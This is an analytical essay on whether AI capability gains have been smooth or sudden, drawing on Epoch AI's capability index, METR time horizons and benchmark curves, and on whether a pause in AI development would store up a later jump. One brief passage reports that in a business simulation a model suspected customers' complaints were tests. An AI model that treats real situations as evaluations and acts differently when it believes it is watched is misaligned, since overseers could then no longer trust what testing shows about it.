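Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set the latest clear record. Epoch AI's newsletter gave it a score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Extending the trend to that day gives 167.9, so Fable 5.2 was 6.1 points, or about five months, ahead of the trend. Its score was at the very top of Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction range for the next record, 164.4 to 173.9. The jump in the table is smaller because GPT-6 Astra, which Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* dates to September, was already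 about three points ahead of the trend.

Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists Fable 5.2 at 173.4 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. These scores are approximate because Epoch AI recalculates them as new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, fell from 154.0 in one Epoch analysis to 153.1 in a later one, so differences of less than a point mean little.

Two records in a row above the trend could be the start of a steeper trend, but two points are not much evidence. The record also did not give Anthropic a lasting lead. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Epoch AI found that Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

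Whether there was a jump in 2024 depends on which curve is fitted to the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models and tested how well each predicted the models released in the next six months. Two separate straight lines did best on three of the four measures. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did nearly as well, and these show gradual acceleration with no break.

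The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on such problems. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. The speed-up may therefore be narrower than the ECI suggests, although WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

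### Was Claude Mythos a step change?

In spring 2026, METR's results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed many observers, and one forecaster worried that the model had "broken" METR's graph. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was much better at coding than its predecessors but not far off the ECI trend.

Public scores support Marcus on the second point. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 162.5, about half a point above the trend. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* reports that in the later 5.2 release, Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. If that was also true of version 5, the public evidence shows no jump at the frontier.

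It does show a large step for Anthropic. The company's previous best public model, released twelve days earlier, had scored 157.7, so Fable 5 added four months of progress at once. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.7 in April, so the step mostly brought Anthropic level with a competitor.

The dispute is harder to settle for Anthropic's internal scores. METR's estimate that the pace nearly doubled includes unreleased models, and a single jump at Mythos can't easily explain their scores. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and proposed a substantial jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, which also fits the points quite well.

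The mixture would be slightly better news, because a one-off step may not recur, while a steeper slope continues. Too few data points have been published for anyone outside Anthropic to tell which of the two accounts is right. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier.

### How long a task can AI complete?

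METR's time horizon is a second way to judge how smooth progress has been. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. A model usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person.

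*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) puts the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates for other models, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest.

| Model | Task length at 50 percent success |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the original ChatGPT) | 30 seconds |
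| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1, December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about a work week |

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months. Progress on this scale has been fast and has sped up, but no model is years ahead of the one before it.

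The measurements are too rough to rule out smaller jumps. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months, so the estimate could miss a jump equal to half a year of progress. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that could show its limit, and METR later warned that its existing tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

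In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Its new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. The increase from 12 hours in February to a 40-hour week in September is 1.7 doublings in a little over seven months. That is close to the earlier pace, though METR changed the tasks in between.

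A smooth curve on METR's tests may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other people, rarely limit resources and seldom penalize mistakes. Using data from AI companies' own work, Naam estimates that AI can complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 percent success. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while a specialist could be up to ten times as fast.

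Even on real work, AI improved substantially. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of research tasks of that length without help in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. At METR's latest rate, it would have doubled almost twice. Naam is clearly right that benchmarks exaggerate how long a task AI can handle, but these figures give less support to the claim that they exaggerate the pace of improvement.

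### Why single tests show sudden leaps

Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly than the ECI. For example, Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

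A steady rise in ability can produce a leap like this. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, showing the score to expect from a model with a given ECI. A curve of this kind has the form:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ECI − d)))

Here d is the ECI at which a model gets half the problems right, and a sets how steep the curve is. The record ECI was about 147.5 in July 2025 and 169 in September 2026. A curve with a = 0.31 and d = 157 passes through both FrontierMath results:

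| ECI | 147.5 | 150 | 154 | 157 | 160 | 164 | 169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 5% | 10% | 28% | 50% | 72% | 90% | 98% |

Between 154 and 160, the score rises from 28 to 72 percent. At 14 points a year, that six-point rise takes about five months. Two results can't prove that mathematical ability rose this steadily, but they can be explained without a jump. The change was still dramatic for someone who needs hard problems solved.

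Other leaps are probably real, and an index can hide them. Suppose an index averages 40 tests, and each normally rises by 3 points with a new model. If one rises by 40 instead, the average goes up by 3.9 points rather than 3, which looks like ordinary variation.

Fable 5.2 is a good example of uneven progress. It scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* dates the earlier model to 1 September, so the score more than doubled in ten weeks. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in between, scored 39.4. Zvi lists much smaller changes from Opus 5.5 on other tests, with gains of about one point on command-line work and two points on using a computer through its screen, and a loss of almost six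 points on a programming test.

Without earlier RoboDojo records, nobody can say how many years of progress the gain represents. Even with a steady ECI, a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks, could change suddenly, so anyone worried about that ability should track it directly.

### Emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about sudden gains in individual skills since 2022, when Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and no one could predict it from those models' results.

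Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring caused much of the suddenness. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for an almost correct answer. If a sum has a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right 60 percent of the time gets the whole answer right 8 percent of the time. A model that gets each digit right 90 percent of the time gets the whole answer right 59 percent of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead, the improvement was gradual.

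This explains many of the early examples, but it is only partly reassuring. Partial credit gives warning only if someone measures it beforehand, and for many purposes an almost-right answer is useless. One legal benchmark, for instance, gives zero for any serious factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 on this benchmark, although the two models are about equal on the ECI.

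Later work found sudden changes in ability that scoring doesn't explain. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, one model would learn the skill and another of the same size would fail. The probability of success rose smoothly with size, but any single model mostly either had the skill or lacked it. Companies usually can't afford to repeat their largest training runs, so they see only one of the possible outcomes. If the same thing happens in large models, a skill could appear or fail to appear partly by luck.

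Epoch AI's 2026 result on reasoning models points to another cause, a change in training. The ECI and Epoch AI's mathematics index already allow for the S-shaped curves of individual tests, so all-or-nothing scoring can't easily explain the break in 2024. Together, these results suggest that making models larger usually improves the underlying ability gradually when nothing else changes, while a new method can raise many abilities at once.

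### Which abilities are behind?

Progress has been much less even than it has been smooth. In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues divided human thinking into ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and scored models against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 got 27 points out of 100 and GPT-5 got 57.

GPT-5 scored the full 10 points in mathematics and in reading and writing, but only 7 for reasoning, 4 for vision and none for storing new long-term memories. GPT-4 had scored zero on four of the ten abilities, so developers had closed several gaps. But the difference between the best and worst scores grew from 8 points to 10. The scoring weights every ability equally by choice, though lacking a single ability such as memory could hold a system back far more than the loss of 10 points suggests.

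METR found in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that the length of tasks AI can handle has also grown exponentially in fields beyond programming, such as self-driving and computer use, but from very different levels. METR expects these lengths to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If they double every four months, a field where AI handles tasks a hundredth as long as in the leading field is more than two years behind, and a field at a thousandth is more than three.

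AI's abilities in mathematics and robot control were uneven in late 2026. GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. In November, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave language models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The two results aren't on the same scale, but most adults could do simple physical tasks, while almost none could solve the mathematics problems.

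AI performance is also uneven within office work. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the software to run finished models.

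The gaps have become harder to describe as models have improved. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with weak spots that no longer show up as simple errors. Some weak spots are still easy to see. Zvi reports that in a business simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs, Fable 5.2 paid 40 percent more than necessary for its inventory and suspected that customers' complaints were tests.

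None of this proves that modest extra effort could produce more progress on any path. AI may be poor at judgment because judgment is hard to train. Reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, and it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

Robot control is a better candidate for a lagging path. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 percent on RoboDojo and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, although they were only about five points apart on the ECI. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 improved even at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. So GPT-6 Astra's low score did not reflect a limit on what language models of that generation could do. Only Anthropic knows whether closing the gap took a modest effort.

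If large, easy gains remain in several such areas, smooth progress so far is a poor reason to expect no sudden jumps there. Developers could make those gains in one release, as they seem to have done with RoboDojo.

### Steady progress still surprised people

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

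Todd was more bullish than most, but his forecast was also too low. He predicted that the best model would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September.

Scores that follow an S-shaped curve rise fastest near the middle, so a modest error in timing there produces a very large error in the score. Todd's error of 62 percentage points is therefore weaker evidence of an unforeseen jump than its size suggests. If scores on the whole benchmark rose at the same pace as those on Tier 4, models passed 32 percent in about February 2026, ten or eleven months earlier than he forecast.

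This matters for safety because governments and companies plan around dates and thresholds. Smooth progress gives useful warning only to people who extrapolate the right trend and believe the result. A legislator who expected models to solve a third of these problems at the end of the year would have found them solving nearly all of them in the autumn, even though no single model had jumped far ahead of the last.

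Epoch AI's trend, based on data from before September 2026, came within about six points of a record set in November. It therefore passed a fairer test than most curves drawn in hindsight. Its prediction was still too low, as were most of the forecasts Todd scored.

### One approach, several companies

All thirteen models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026 were large language models trained to reason. They were rival products on one main research path, so their smooth progress is better evidence for Christiano's argument about heavy investment than for the argument that broad progress prevents jumps by averaging over many independent paths.

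Competition on that path did make progress smoother. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen record-setting models. Without them, and with all other releases unchanged, the best score would have risen by 6.1 points when Gemini 3 Pro appeared in November 2025 and by 4.8 points when Fable 5 appeared. The actual increases were 2.8 and 0.8 points. Other companies might have behaved differently without OpenAI, but the comparison shows how a large improvement by one company can raise the best score only slightly when several developers are at similar levels.

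The break in 2024 shows the weakness of relying on one approach. Reasoning models raised general scores, mathematics scores and the length of tasks AI could complete, all together. Because these abilities were highly correlated, averaging over them did little to smooth out the change. Faster algorithmic progress or another training method could again move most of them at once. Having several competitors offers little protection if they all adopt the same advance within months.

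The record contains almost no information about rival approaches. Early progress on a brain-like method, such as the one Byrnes expects, might not show up in the ECI. Three years of smooth progress on the leading path can lower the estimated chance of a large jump on that path, but it should change the estimate for a neglected rival very little.

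## Does pausing AI development store up a later jump?

The best AI models have improved fairly steadily in recent years, partly because several companies keep releasing new ones within months of each other. A pause would interrupt this. If chips and ideas kept improving while nobody trained more capable models, the first models after the pause might be far better than the last ones before it, and safety researchers would have had nothing in between to study. Some people conclude that a pause could be more dangerous than steady progress. Others expect progress to resume from roughly where it stopped.

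### Resume or catch up?

In 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman described two possible effects of a pause for AI Impacts. In the resumption scenario, progress continues at its old rate after the pause, so a two-year pause delays every later AI model by two years. In the catch-up scenario, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the pause, and companies return to it as soon as they are allowed to. Stein-Perlman thinks the actual effect would fall somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

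A simple formula covers both models and everything between them:

gain soon after the pause = f × r × P

Here r is the normal yearly rate of progress, P is the length of the pause in years, and f is the fraction of the missed progress that companies recover when the pause ends. The resumption model sets f = 0, and the catch-up model sets f = 1. The best score on the ECI has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a two-year pause with f = 0.5 would be followed by a jump of 0.5 × 14 × 2 = 14 points, or a normal year's progress. If progress then continued at its old rate, AI would remain a year behind where it would have been without the pause.

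| Catch-up fraction (f) | Gain after a two-year pause | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 2 years |
| 0.25 | 7 points | 1.5 years |
| 0.5 | 14 points | 1 year |
| 0.75 | 21 points | 6 months |
| 1 | 28 points | none |

The bigger the jump after a pause, the less lasting delay the pause achieves. If development catches up fully, the pause delays it only while the pause is in effect.

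The gain would arrive gradually, because large training runs take months. If companies recovered the 14 points over six months, on top of the 7 they would normally gain in that time, progress would be three times as fast as usual. If they took two years, it would be only one and a half times as fast. Sceptics of the overhang argument emphasise this point. If the last stretch before superhuman AI would have taken only a year or two anyway, catching up would leave safety researchers less time with powerful models only if it went much faster than that.

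To estimate f, Stein-Perlman suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if it had been trained with the same amount of computing in 2018. By the older estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, five years of progress are worth a factor of about 240, so the 2018 model would have been no better than one trained in 2023 with 1/240 as much computing. Chips that accumulate during a pause therefore can't allow AI to catch up fully unless algorithms improve too.

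### What would keep growing?

Anton Leicht (2024) argues in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear* that resources build up when AI stalls. The paper is about plateaus caused by technical or financial trouble, but much of the argument also applies to a legal pause. Computing gets cheaper, energy supplies grow and more people train for technical work, because many industries want these things. In Leicht's example, if the language models of 2024 had arrived when computing was 100 times more cost-efficient, they would have improved much faster, leaving less time to study them or pass laws. People would also adopt the next generation of AI faster after a plateau, since they would already have the software and habits to use it.

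Some work that directly helps AI would also continue. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project considers a pause in which companies may use their computers only to serve customers. It expects engineers to keep making models cheaper to run and warns that companies might prepare training data for later.

Opponents of this view argue that AI companies create most of the demand for these resources. If they can't train larger models, they will order fewer chips. Chip makers will then build fewer factories, investors will put their money elsewhere and fewer students will enter the field. A pause that held back only one input would let the others accumulate, but a pause that holds back all of them leaves much less to drive a jump when it ends. Opponents cite the chip shortage of 2023 as a sign that manufacturers were cautious even during a boom, and would be more cautious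 if their largest customers stopped growing.

One LessWrong reader replied that after a three-year pause, chips would deliver 64 times the performance per dollar, algorithms would be 64 times as efficient and companies would spend eight times as much. The first training run would then effectively be about 32,000 times as large. But this calculation assumes that the pause slows only the training runs, and the two sides disagree about whether that is true.

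The same reader made the better point that people would still pay to use existing models during a pause. This has become more important since 2023. Given the recent shortage of computing power, a pause on training alone would probably not leave chip makers without orders. A long pause might still reduce investment, because much of the money going into data centres depends on the hope of better models.

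Companies also learn by doing. Stein-Perlman expects a training run of 10^28 operations to go better if the company did one of 10^27 a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, attract talented staff, produce useful data and help with research. A pause interrupts all of this, so he thinks full catch-up is even less realistic than it first appears. The lost help with research is probably now a weaker reason to expect a low f, because the models that exist in late 2026 could keep helping with research during a pause unless the rules forbade it.

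A rough calculation shows how these considerations combine. Training budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms and data improve about sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, computing then supplies about 44 percent of progress and algorithms and data supply 56 percent. Let c and a be the share of its normal pace that each keeps up during the pause, and let u be the share of the accumulated progress that companies can use in their first training runs afterwards. Then:

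f = u × (0.44 × c + 0.56 × a)

If chips keep 90 percent of their normal pace, algorithms keep 80 percent, and companies can use 90 percent of the result, then f is 0.76 and a two-year pause ends with a gain of about 21 points. If the three figures are 40, 20 and 70 percent, f is 0.20 and the gain is about 6 points. Nobody has measured any of these figures for a pause, so the calculation mainly shows that reasonable people can differ by a factor of four about the size of the jump.

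### Do better algorithms need large training runs?

If researchers need enormous computers to find better algorithms, a ban on large training runs would slow that search too. Several recent papers test this by looking at past discoveries.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett estimated how much computing the original experiments took for 36 innovations used in the main stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. A limit equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would still have allowed about half of these innovations, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computing because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

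Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind will need about 10^24 operations in 2028. That is 1% to 10% of what companies used to train frontier models in 2025, so a pause that stopped only the largest training runs would allow most of this research to continue.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so researchers used more computing in total, including on failed attempts, than he counted. But researchers with less computing would probably have used it more carefully. He also left out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the later stages of training, which have since become much more important.

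Counting innovations also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) estimated how much computing each of several innovations was equivalent to, and whether its benefit depended on scale. By its estimates, the transformer was equivalent to having 20 to 50 times as much computing, and mixture-of-experts, which activates only part of a model for each word, to having 7 to 11 times as much. Both help most in large models. A better way of encoding each word's position in a text was equivalent to only 1.7 times as much, but it helped models of every size.

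Sanderson and colleagues trained small models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. With sparse attention, which lets a model ignore much of the earlier text, the smaller model was about half as efficient as the ordinary design, and the larger model was almost as efficient. They conclude that AI would keep improving if computing power stopped growing, but that the most valuable advances tend to depend on scale.

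Gundlach and colleagues go further and suggest that limits on computing, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. Their reason is that the two innovations behind most of the efficiency gains they could trace help large models most. This need not contradict Barnett, because discovering a method can take much less computing than benefiting from it. By Barnett's estimate, the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight chips. Most of the benefit came later, when companies trained much larger models.

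A pause could store up a later jump if researchers kept finding better methods in small experiments while the rules prevented anyone from using them at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training computation to make use of them. Suppose both start at 1 on some scale. During a pause, algorithms improve to 4 while training computation stays at 1, so capability stays at 1. If companies have enough spare chips to raise training computation to 4 when the pause ends, capability jumps to 4.

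Researchers would miss some methods that look poor in small models, but they could find others by testing several small sizes and checking whether a method improves as models grow, as sparse attention did. A ceiling near today's largest training runs would leave a very wide range of sizes to test. I therefore expect such a pause to hold back the use of new algorithms much more than their discovery, which suggests a fairly high f.

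### How fast would the catch-up be?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out a case of partial catch-up exactly. He models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months without a pause. He assumes that a company's computing power doubles every six months, whether or not it pauses, and that four times as much computing makes research twice as fast. If the company pauses for d months, starting in month z, then a milestone that it would have reached in month t comes in month t′ instead:

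2^(t′/12) = 2^(t/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1)

If the company pauses for a year at the start, it finishes in month 23.2 instead of month 18. It recovers almost seven of the twelve months, but gradually, without a sudden jump. If it starts the same pause in month 15, it finishes in month 28.6 and recovers only 1.4 months. But the last stretch then takes 1.6 months instead of three. In Gan's scenario, that stretch accounts for half of the gain in capability and three quarters of the danger.

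Gan finds that the early pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. The company waits while its models are still fairly safe, then spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the risk, because the company spends the year with a more dangerous model in use.

This result assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. Gan points out that if haste makes each step more dangerous, faster catch-up could cancel the benefit. Most people who worry about overhangs believe that haste does add danger, so his model can't settle the argument. The 75 percent figure is also an assumption, which he took from an example by the AI Futures Project.

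The catch-up could be much faster after a longer pause. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) examines what would happen if Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, broke down. The agreement would halt software progress from about 2030, while total computing power grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing makes runaway AI research about five times as fast. After a breakdown in 2033, research would therefore be 25 times as fast, and a year of progress would take about two weeks. After a breakdown in 2040, it would be about 600 times as fast, and a year of progress would take less than a day.

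These figures depend heavily on the assumed effect of computing on the speed of research. If, as Gan assumes, ten times as much computing makes research only 3.2 times as fast, the same year of research would take about five weeks in 2033 or four days in 2040. Even four days seems too short if researchers have to finish one long training run before planning the next. Still, the AI Futures Project agrees that unused computing could lead to a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends, and it uses the same phrase, "dry tinder".

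### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for past technologies that had improved steadily, stopped for an outside reason such as a war or a law, and then quickly returned to their old trend because something they depended on had kept improving. He searched a database of 135 technologies and AI Impacts' own 21 case studies, several hundred graphs in all, and found no good example.

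The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and a car with a jet engine broke the record. Rapid progress followed for two years, but it fell short of the old trend and then stopped again. Few people were spending much money on the record, so nobody tried a jet engine sooner.

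On a graph, progress in optical cables fits the expected pattern better, with a pause followed by a rapid return to the trend. But the pause happened because engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation of cables would work, not because of a ban.

Heninger also considered Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient. He couldn't find reliable figures for the cost of making alcohol, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that prices suddenly collapsed.

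He offers nuclear power as another comparison. Reactors were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s, before stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend. People who want looser rules hope to cut construction costs by a factor of ten. If the old trend had somehow continued in the background, they could hope for a factor of a million.

Heninger's search is good evidence that catch-up isn't a general law of technology, but it is weaker evidence about AI than one would expect from the number of graphs. Most of those technologies never went through a long pause with an outside cause, so they had no chance to catch up. Only a handful of cases test the idea, and some of them lack good data. A reader of AI Impacts also objected that most technologies improve only when people work on them directly, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing, which would get cheaper even during a pause.

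### Warships between the wars

Another reader proposed a counterexample. In 1922, the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, and for years they built hardly any. After the limits lapsed in 1936 and war came, the United States built ships so quickly that, by one set of figures, the total weight of its navy grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Aircraft had also improved a great deal since the agreement, which made new aircraft carriers far more powerful than earlier ones.

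Heninger found a possible overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He then learned that the figures were unreliable because they mixed warships with supply ships and were wrong by a factor of ten in places. He also thought a country's naval tonnage depends mostly on how much it fears a war. A specialist in naval history agreed that, with or without a treaty, the United States would not have built more than 30 large carriers by 1945 if there had been no war.

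The naval case is therefore weak evidence that a pause stores up progress, and is more useful as a warning about how a pause may end. Rivals who abandon an agreement because they fear each other will probably also start spending as much as they can. If an AI pause ended this way, progress could be very rapid even if f were low, because it would come from new spending.

### A jump also needs a sudden end

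A large overhang does no harm while the restriction holds. Stein-Perlman stresses that companies would catch up rapidly only if they escaped the restriction suddenly, and he lists several ways this could happen. The law might expire, or end automatically when some condition is met. A government might repeal it because opinions about AI had changed or a foreign rival had made an alarming advance. A court might find it illegal.

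Heninger thinks most restrictions don't end this way. Governments find it easier to pass rules than to repeal them, and the people who won a temporary ban will usually fight to extend it. When bans do end, milder rules often replace them. In 1974, for example, scientists agreed to stop all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they lifted the general ban, but still forbade some experiments and set strict guidelines for the rest.

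This is reassuring about domestic laws, but less so about agreements between rivals, because one side can abandon them in a crisis. A pause with a fixed end date also differs from the bans Heninger had in mind, because companies can prepare for that date by buying chips and planning training runs.

A pause can also end only for those who evade it. A company might move abroad, or a government might train models in secret. The evader then gets the whole catch-up gain while everyone else remains paused, so its lead could be much larger than after an open repeal. After the naval treaty, Italy understated the weight of its ships and Britain used a loophole.

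In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan calculates that a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it began cheating at the start of a pause. If it began after a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, because its computing power would have kept growing. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret project would find it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

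More monitoring can make up for this, but in Gan's example, after about 19 months the two countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections to deter cheating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. These figures depend on invented values for what each country stands to gain and on the assumption that computing doubles every six months. If the pause also slowed chip production, the agreement could last longer.

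### What different restrictions leave unused

The size of the overhang depends on what a government restricts. The largest comes from stopping one input while the others keep growing.

| Restriction | What builds up | What happens if it suddenly ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the size of training runs | chips, and methods that need large runs | companies can catch up within a few training runs |
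| Halt to software research | chips | research restarts with far more computing |
| Limit on making chips | little, since nobody has made the extra chips | growth resumes as companies build factories |
| Ban on releasing models | unreleased models | the public sees a jump, but the frontier doesn't move |
| Limits on sharing ideas | methods that only some companies know | companies that were behind can catch up |

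A ceiling on training runs would not stop progress completely, because companies could still use better algorithms below it. Suppose that training runs would normally grow fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold. After two years under a fixed ceiling, companies could do training runs 16 times as large as the ceiling allowed, but they would already be using the 36-fold improvement in algorithms. By the rough shares above, about 16 of the usual 28 ECI points would have arrived during the two years, and about 12 could still come once the ceiling was lifted. Methods that work best at large scale would delay more of the gains until then.

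To stop progress altogether, a government would have to lower the ceiling sixfold every year to cancel out better algorithms. After two years, companies could do training runs 16 × 36 = 576 times as large as the rules allowed. So a ceiling strict enough to work as a full pause creates a much larger overhang than a fixed one. A high fixed ceiling, however, might have little effect. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a ceiling at that level would not have stopped those models.

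A ceiling also lets companies that are behind catch up while the leader has to wait. When the ceiling is lifted, several companies may start from the same point. That makes it less likely that one will jump far ahead of the others, but it also takes away the lead that a careful company could have used to work on safety.

Halting software research while chips accumulate could be more dangerous than a ceiling. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* concludes that, if powerful AI is close, pausing improvements in software efficiency can greatly increase the maximum speed of a later takeoff, partly because developers could run more AI researchers from the start of the takeoff. Forethought makes a similar objection to Plan A.

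By contrast, if a limit on chips ended suddenly, computing power would still take years to grow, because manufacturers would first have to build the missing factories. But existing chips would remain in use, and better algorithms would steadily increase what they could do. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, those algorithms would improve more slowly without more computing power, though Barnett's results suggest that only very tight limits would slow their discovery much.

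Stein-Perlman says that slowing the spread of ideas, or making computing more expensive, clearly doesn't create the kind of overhang people fear from a pause. This seems right for frontier AI. A tax on computing, for instance, would lead manufacturers to make fewer chips, so companies would have few spare chips to use if the government repealed the tax.

Limits on sharing ideas may store up some progress for companies behind the frontier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company can keep its advances in algorithms and data secret, which could substantially slow the others. If those secrets leaked all at once, a competitor with enough chips could quickly gain several years of the leader's improvements. Many more companies might suddenly be able to build AI as good as the world's best, though the leak would not make the best AI any better.

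## When is delay worth its cost, and how can it end without a jump?

A company that slows its work on AI may lose customers, and a country that does so may lose its lead over a rival. People who want a slowdown can therefore expect only a limited delay, and they disagree about whether to use it now or save it until AI is more capable. Others think a long delay would do more harm than good.

### Early or late?

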